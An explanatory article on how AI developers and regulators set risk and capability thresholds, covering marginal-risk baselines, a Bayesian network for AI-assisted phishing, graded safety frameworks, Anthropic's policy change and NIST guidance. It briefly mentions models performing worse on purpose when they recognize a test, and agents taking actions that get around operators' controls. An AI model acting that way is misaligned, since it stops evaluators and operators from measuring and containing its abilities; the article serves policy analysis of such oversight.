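| At most 0.15 percentage points more risk than with existing models | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | Yes |

The first row is a risk threshold, the kind aviation regulators use. It limits the harm people care about and lets the developer choose its safeguards. But the developer has to estimate how many people will try, how much the model will help them, and how many will then succeed. It can test part of the second estimate but has to guess most of the rest. If only 10 people a year tried, the chance of an attack would be 0.1% and the model would pass, so a developer eager to release it would have a reason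 to prefer the lower estimate.

The 50% limit in the second row is a capability threshold. Most developers use thresholds of this kind because testers can check them without estimating how many terrorists there are. However, a test score doesn't measure risk directly. Jackson and colleagues point out that the same ability can be manageable in one setting and intolerable in another, depending on the safeguards and on who is trying to do harm. Tests can also miss abilities, because testers may not find the prompts that a determined attacker would, or because the model performs worse on purpose when it recognizes a test.

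The last two rows limit marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline. Measuring this is sensible because withholding a model does little good if a library book offers the same help. The two rows have the same limit and the same estimates, so whether the model passes depends only on the baseline.

Jackson and colleagues found that most developers' frameworks compare new models with what is already available, such as earlier AI models. If five successive releases each added 0.1 percentage points, all five would pass the test in the last row, but the yearly chance of an attack would rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, which is 30 times the risk without AI. A fixed baseline would prevent this. A developer could fairly reply that other models would still be available if it withheld its own.

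### Using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler and colleagues considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore advised companies to set risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They also thought that regulators were ultimately the most legitimate judges of how much risk is too much.

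In the example, a limit of 0.15% a year shared among 20 people allows each a 0.0075% chance of success, or about 1 in 13,000. The developer would ask its experts what share of the steps in the laboratory test a novice with that chance would complete. If they answered about 30%, the capability threshold should be 30% instead of 50%. The new model, at 40%, would then fail both tests.

The developer still has to judge how a test score translates into a real chance of success. But it does so before it sees the results, and outsiders can ask why it chose 30%. They can also ask for a new calculation when circumstances change. If the number of people trying doubled to 40, the acceptable chance of success for each would halve, and the capability threshold would have to fall.

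*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the 2025 proposal based on older safety-critical industries, added safeguards to this approach. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it pairs each measure of risk with a measure of how well the safeguards work. When a model reaches the risk threshold, its safeguards have to reach a matching threshold. For example, once novices could complete 30% of the steps, the developer's filters might have to block 99% of dangerous requests from expert testers. If the filters couldn't, the developer would pause development or deployment until they could. The developer should also use a model of how harm could occur to show that blocking 99% would keep the remaining risk within its tolerance.

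### UC Berkeley's profile and intolerable-risk recommendations

UC Berkeley's 2025 profile, by Barrett and colleagues, applies similar ideas to NIST's framework. Its version of MAP 1.5 calls for thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks, so an organization that tolerated every risk would not be following it.

Several of the profile's other priority steps supply the information a developer needs to set such a threshold. The developer identifies foreseeable misuse, such as help with weapons (MAP 1.1). It also considers whether the model could have catastrophic effects, including through related failures in many places at once or loss of human control (MAP 5.1), and has teams of testers look for dangerous abilities (MEASURE 1.1). Barrett and colleagues also want developers to keep tracking important risks that nobody can measure yet, so that the decision still takes them into account.

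The profile also makes it harder for a developer to leave risk management to its customers. Under GOVERN 2.1, an organization takes responsibility for the risk management tasks it can do much better than others in the supply chain. A company that trains a model can test it for dangerous biological knowledge far more easily than a hospital that uses it to summarize notes. But the profile's summary of these steps doesn't specify what level of risk would be unacceptable.

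Deepika Raman and colleagues, also at UC Berkeley, were more specific in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They recommended thresholds for some of the risks in eight categories, ranging from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and economic disruption. Because the evidence is thin and models change quickly, they advised aiming for good thresholds instead of waiting for perfect ones. They also recommended building a margin of safety into each threshold, since estimates of risk and of how well safeguards work may be wrong.

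A developer unsure about its 30% threshold might lower it to 20%, so that a model that performed somewhat better when criminals used it than in laboratory tests would still be under 30%. Choosing the size of this margin also requires judgment, because a wide margin would keep some harmless models off the market and a narrow one might not cover the error in the tests.

### A Bayesian network for cyber risk

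In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues, including Raman, proposed a way to estimate how close a model is to such a threshold. They started with a slightly modified version of one of the 2025 recommendations on cyberattacks. Under this version, a risk is intolerable if a model's knowledge, tool use and ease of access change attackers' methods so much that defenders can't keep up, or change the threat rapidly or dramatically. The researchers acknowledge that this wording is still vague. Their main contribution is a method for breaking it into measurable parts.

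The method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has several possible states and a probability for each. An arrow from one variable to another means the first affects the probabilities of the second. When new evidence about one variable arrives, software updates the probabilities of the others.

The researchers use phishing as their case study. The attackers' variables include how convincing AI-written messages are, how well attackers can tailor them to a victim, how much of the work they can automate, and how many messages they send. The defenders' variables include email filters, staff training and the safeguards that stop a model from writing phishing messages. The final variable in their illustrative network is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

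A much smaller network illustrates the arithmetic. Its three variables are whether a phishing message is as good as an expert's, whether it gets past the company's filter, and whether the employee clicks on it. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on messages from an automated AI system, about the same as for messages by human experts, while 12% clicked on ordinary phishing messages. The other figures in this example are invented.

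| | Before the new model | With the new model | With the new model and a better filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages of expert quality | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| Expert-quality messages that pass the filter | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Ordinary messages that pass the filter | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that a message gets a click | 3.7% | 8.8% | 2.3% |

The first result is (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.54) + (0.7 × 0.05 × 0.12) = 0.0366. The new model more than doubles the risk, but a better filter brings it below the original level. A capability threshold would give the same result in the last two columns, because the model's ability is the same in both.

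The network can also be used to estimate the probability of a cause given its outcome. If an employee has clicked on a message, the chance that it was of expert quality is 0.0324 ÷ 0.0366, or about 89%, before the new model and about 99% after it. Investigators could use such results to see which causes matter most. They could also change one input at a time to find which ability would bring the risk closest to the threshold if it improved unexpectedly.

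For a given threshold, a full network would output probabilities for states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable". If it gave a 15% probability of "intolerable", a developer would still need a rule for how to respond. Jackson and colleagues therefore want rules that link the probabilities to actions, such as closer monitoring or limits on release. They describe the definition of intolerable risk as a question for society that can't be settled with statistics.

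Many of the inputs would also be guesses. There is no standard way to turn a test result into a probability, so nobody can say what score on a cybersecurity test means that 80% of phishing messages will be of expert quality. There is little data on attacks that used AI, and security companies' reports may exaggerate the threats their products address. Where data is missing, the researchers would use expert opinion and give more weight to more confident experts, which could make the results worse if those experts were not also more accurate.

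Checking the finished network is difficult too, because there is no record of intolerable AI risks to compare it with. The researchers suggest several tests, including whether the network covers all the important variables and whether it would have predicted later incidents. So far they have built only small "toy" versions. Even a good network would need regular structural changes as attackers' methods changed.

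Phishing is one of the easier cases because researchers could compare some of a network's predictions with actual attacks. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, observed more than 1.1 million attacks in the second quarter of 2025. Researchers couldn't check predictions about AI-assisted pandemics this way. Jackson and colleagues argue that a network is still useful for very rare events because it makes people state what would have to happen first. Two experts who disagreed about the risk could at least find out which step they disagreed about.

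### The thresholds developers use

Most existing thresholds come from AI developers, many of which published safety frameworks after the 2024 Seoul summit. Jackson and colleagues compared the cyberattack thresholds in these frameworks. The table paraphrases five of those thresholds, from the framework versions they reviewed.

| Developer | Threshold for cyberattacks | What an outsider would still need to know |
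|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | How much help is enough, and how much harm is severe |
| Amazon | The model gives a moderately skilled person "material" help, beyond other public tools, to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them | How much help is material |
| OpenAI ("High" level) | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Which targets are reasonably hardened |
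| Meta | The model finds and exploits flaws that would take expert teams a month or more, much more cheaply or quickly | How much cheaper or quicker |
| Magic | The model cuts an expert attacker's costs of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure to a tenth or less | How to measure the cost |

Magic, a small developer of coding models, and Meta came closest to giving figures. Other developers had no threshold for cyberattacks. xAI relied on training its models to refuse harmful requests and planned to publish thresholds later. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk without saying how much of it was unacceptable.

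The researchers mainly criticize these thresholds for being yes-or-no tests with no probabilities. A model just below the line counts as safe and one just above it as dangerous, even if the tests can't reliably tell them apart. Many thresholds also don't define the attacker. A model that can't help a beginner break into a bank might be very useful to an expert, so a company that tested it only with beginners would underestimate the risk.

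For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI graded 12 companies' entire frameworks in December 2025. They derived 65 criteria from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and calculated weighted averages. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

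Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. These scores are very low given that a company could earn credit without estimating any probabilities. One criterion required only a clear statement of the most risk the company would accept in each area, such as an amount of economic damage, a number of deaths or a description of a scenario. The frameworks tended to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving criteria for applying them.

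Defining a tolerance was part of a wider category, risk analysis and evaluation, which also covered thresholds for models and safeguards. OpenAI scored highest in this category, at 28%, followed by Meta at 27%. Naver scored 7% and Cohere 5%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion in the category would have scored only 39%. The same calculation gave 75% for governance, which includes audits and who makes decisions. Companies could therefore improve their governance a lot by copying one another, but they had few good examples of how to set a tolerance.

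The scores have important limits:

- **They measure documents.** A careful company with a short framework could score worse than a careless one with a long framework.
- **They reward having a threshold, whatever its level.** A company that clearly stated that it would accept a 1 in 10 chance of disaster could do well on that criterion.
- **SaferAI was not a neutral judge.** Its staff helped write the framework behind the criteria. It also contributed to the safety framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, a connection the researchers disclosed.
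- **Other people might grade differently.** Several researchers checked the scores, but the line between "partially" and "moderately" addressing a criterion is not sharp. SaferAI ranked Meta just above Google DeepMind, for example, while two other assessments that looked at more than the frameworks ranked Google DeepMind higher.

The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them. The finding on risk tolerance depends less on fine judgments than the ranking does, because no company came close to a good score.

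The low scores may partly reflect a lack of agreed methods. In their April 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues identify open problems in both setting risk criteria and deciding whether to accept a risk. They distinguish problems caused by expert disagreement from those caused by companies not doing what experts already recommend. A company that leaves its tolerance undefined is not following existing recommendations, since under risk management standards, organizations should set their criteria at the planning stage. Choosing the right tolerance level for an AI catastrophe is much closer to a problem of expert disagreement.

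Ziosi and colleagues also show that the definition of risk affects what an acceptance criterion covers. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives, which can include opportunities. Under that definition, a company might weigh possible deaths against the profits from a successful launch. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writing safety standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Their review gives priority to the Guide 51 definition and doesn't count transferring or accepting a risk as mitigation. It doesn't recommend a level of acceptable risk, since its purpose is to identify problems for others to solve.

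### How long developers' limits last

Developers can change their own limits, and several have. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key cyberattack tasks. OpenAI later removed the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests.

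Anthropic made the most prominent change. In February 2026, version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's 2023 commitment to pause the training or release of more capable models if it could not make them safe enough, whatever its competitors were doing. SaferAI ranked Anthropic first based on version 2.2, so the ranking does not reflect this change.

Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It had hoped its policy would encourage other companies and governments to adopt similar limits, but governments had done less than it expected. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic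 will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits Anthropic to publishing regular risk reports, such as those METR reviewed.

The argument about competitors is a form of marginal-risk reasoning. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a pause by Anthropic may prevent little harm. That may be correct in a particular case, but every leading developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all act on it, none will pause. A limit that applies only when competitors accept it too is in effect a proposal for an agreement or a law.

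The argument about testing is less convincing as a reason to drop the commitment. If a company can't tell whether a model is dangerous, it could also widen its margin of safety. Anthropic's old policy let it apply stronger safeguards as a precaution when it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Taking that precaution is much easier when the safeguards are practical than when the only safe response is to stop.

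Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft of the policy, told *Time* in February that he welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but worried that, without clear thresholds, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm. In November, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement objected to Anthropic's racing to build the self-improving AI the company warns about, and that the organizers also cited the February decision.

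The old commitment was specific enough to make the change easy to see. If Anthropic had promised only to act responsibly, outsiders would have had much less to compare with the new policy. California's SB 53 now requires developers to disclose such changes, but it doesn't prevent them.

### NIST's later drafts

Since the AI RMF, NIST has published more specific guidance on dangerous models, but it has not recommended an acceptable level of risk. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), released as drafts in July 2024 and January 2025, covers models that people could misuse to cause serious harm, such as through biological weapons or cyberattacks. The drafts advise developers to anticipate misuse, measure the risk, and make sure they have managed it before releasing a model. The guidance is voluntary, and each developer decides how much misuse risk to tolerate.

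In the second draft, NIST put more emphasis on marginal risk, which a developer assesses by comparing its model with what people could already do without it. The result depends on the baseline, as in the biological weapons example. A developer that included every existing AI model in the baseline would find less added risk than one that included only books and search engines.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) comes closer to linking a trigger with an action. NIST wrote it with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. It covers incidents in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that get around its operator's controls. Under the guidance, companies should shut down the unwanted activity, then verify and strengthen containment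 before they let agents resume. This works somewhat like a threshold, but the trigger is an incident that has already happened, and the practices are voluntary.

NIST's most recent draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers how to measure uplift, the improvement in what people can do when AI ("SI" in the title) helps them. NIST announced the draft on November 24 and invites comments until February 22, 2027.

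An uplift study might give the same laboratory task to three groups of novices. Suppose those with only a search engine completed 20% of the steps, those with an older AI model 37%, and those with the new model 40%. The new model's uplift would be 20 percentage points over the search engine but only 3 over the older model. Better studies would make both figures more reliable, but someone would still have to choose the baseline and decide how much uplift is too much.
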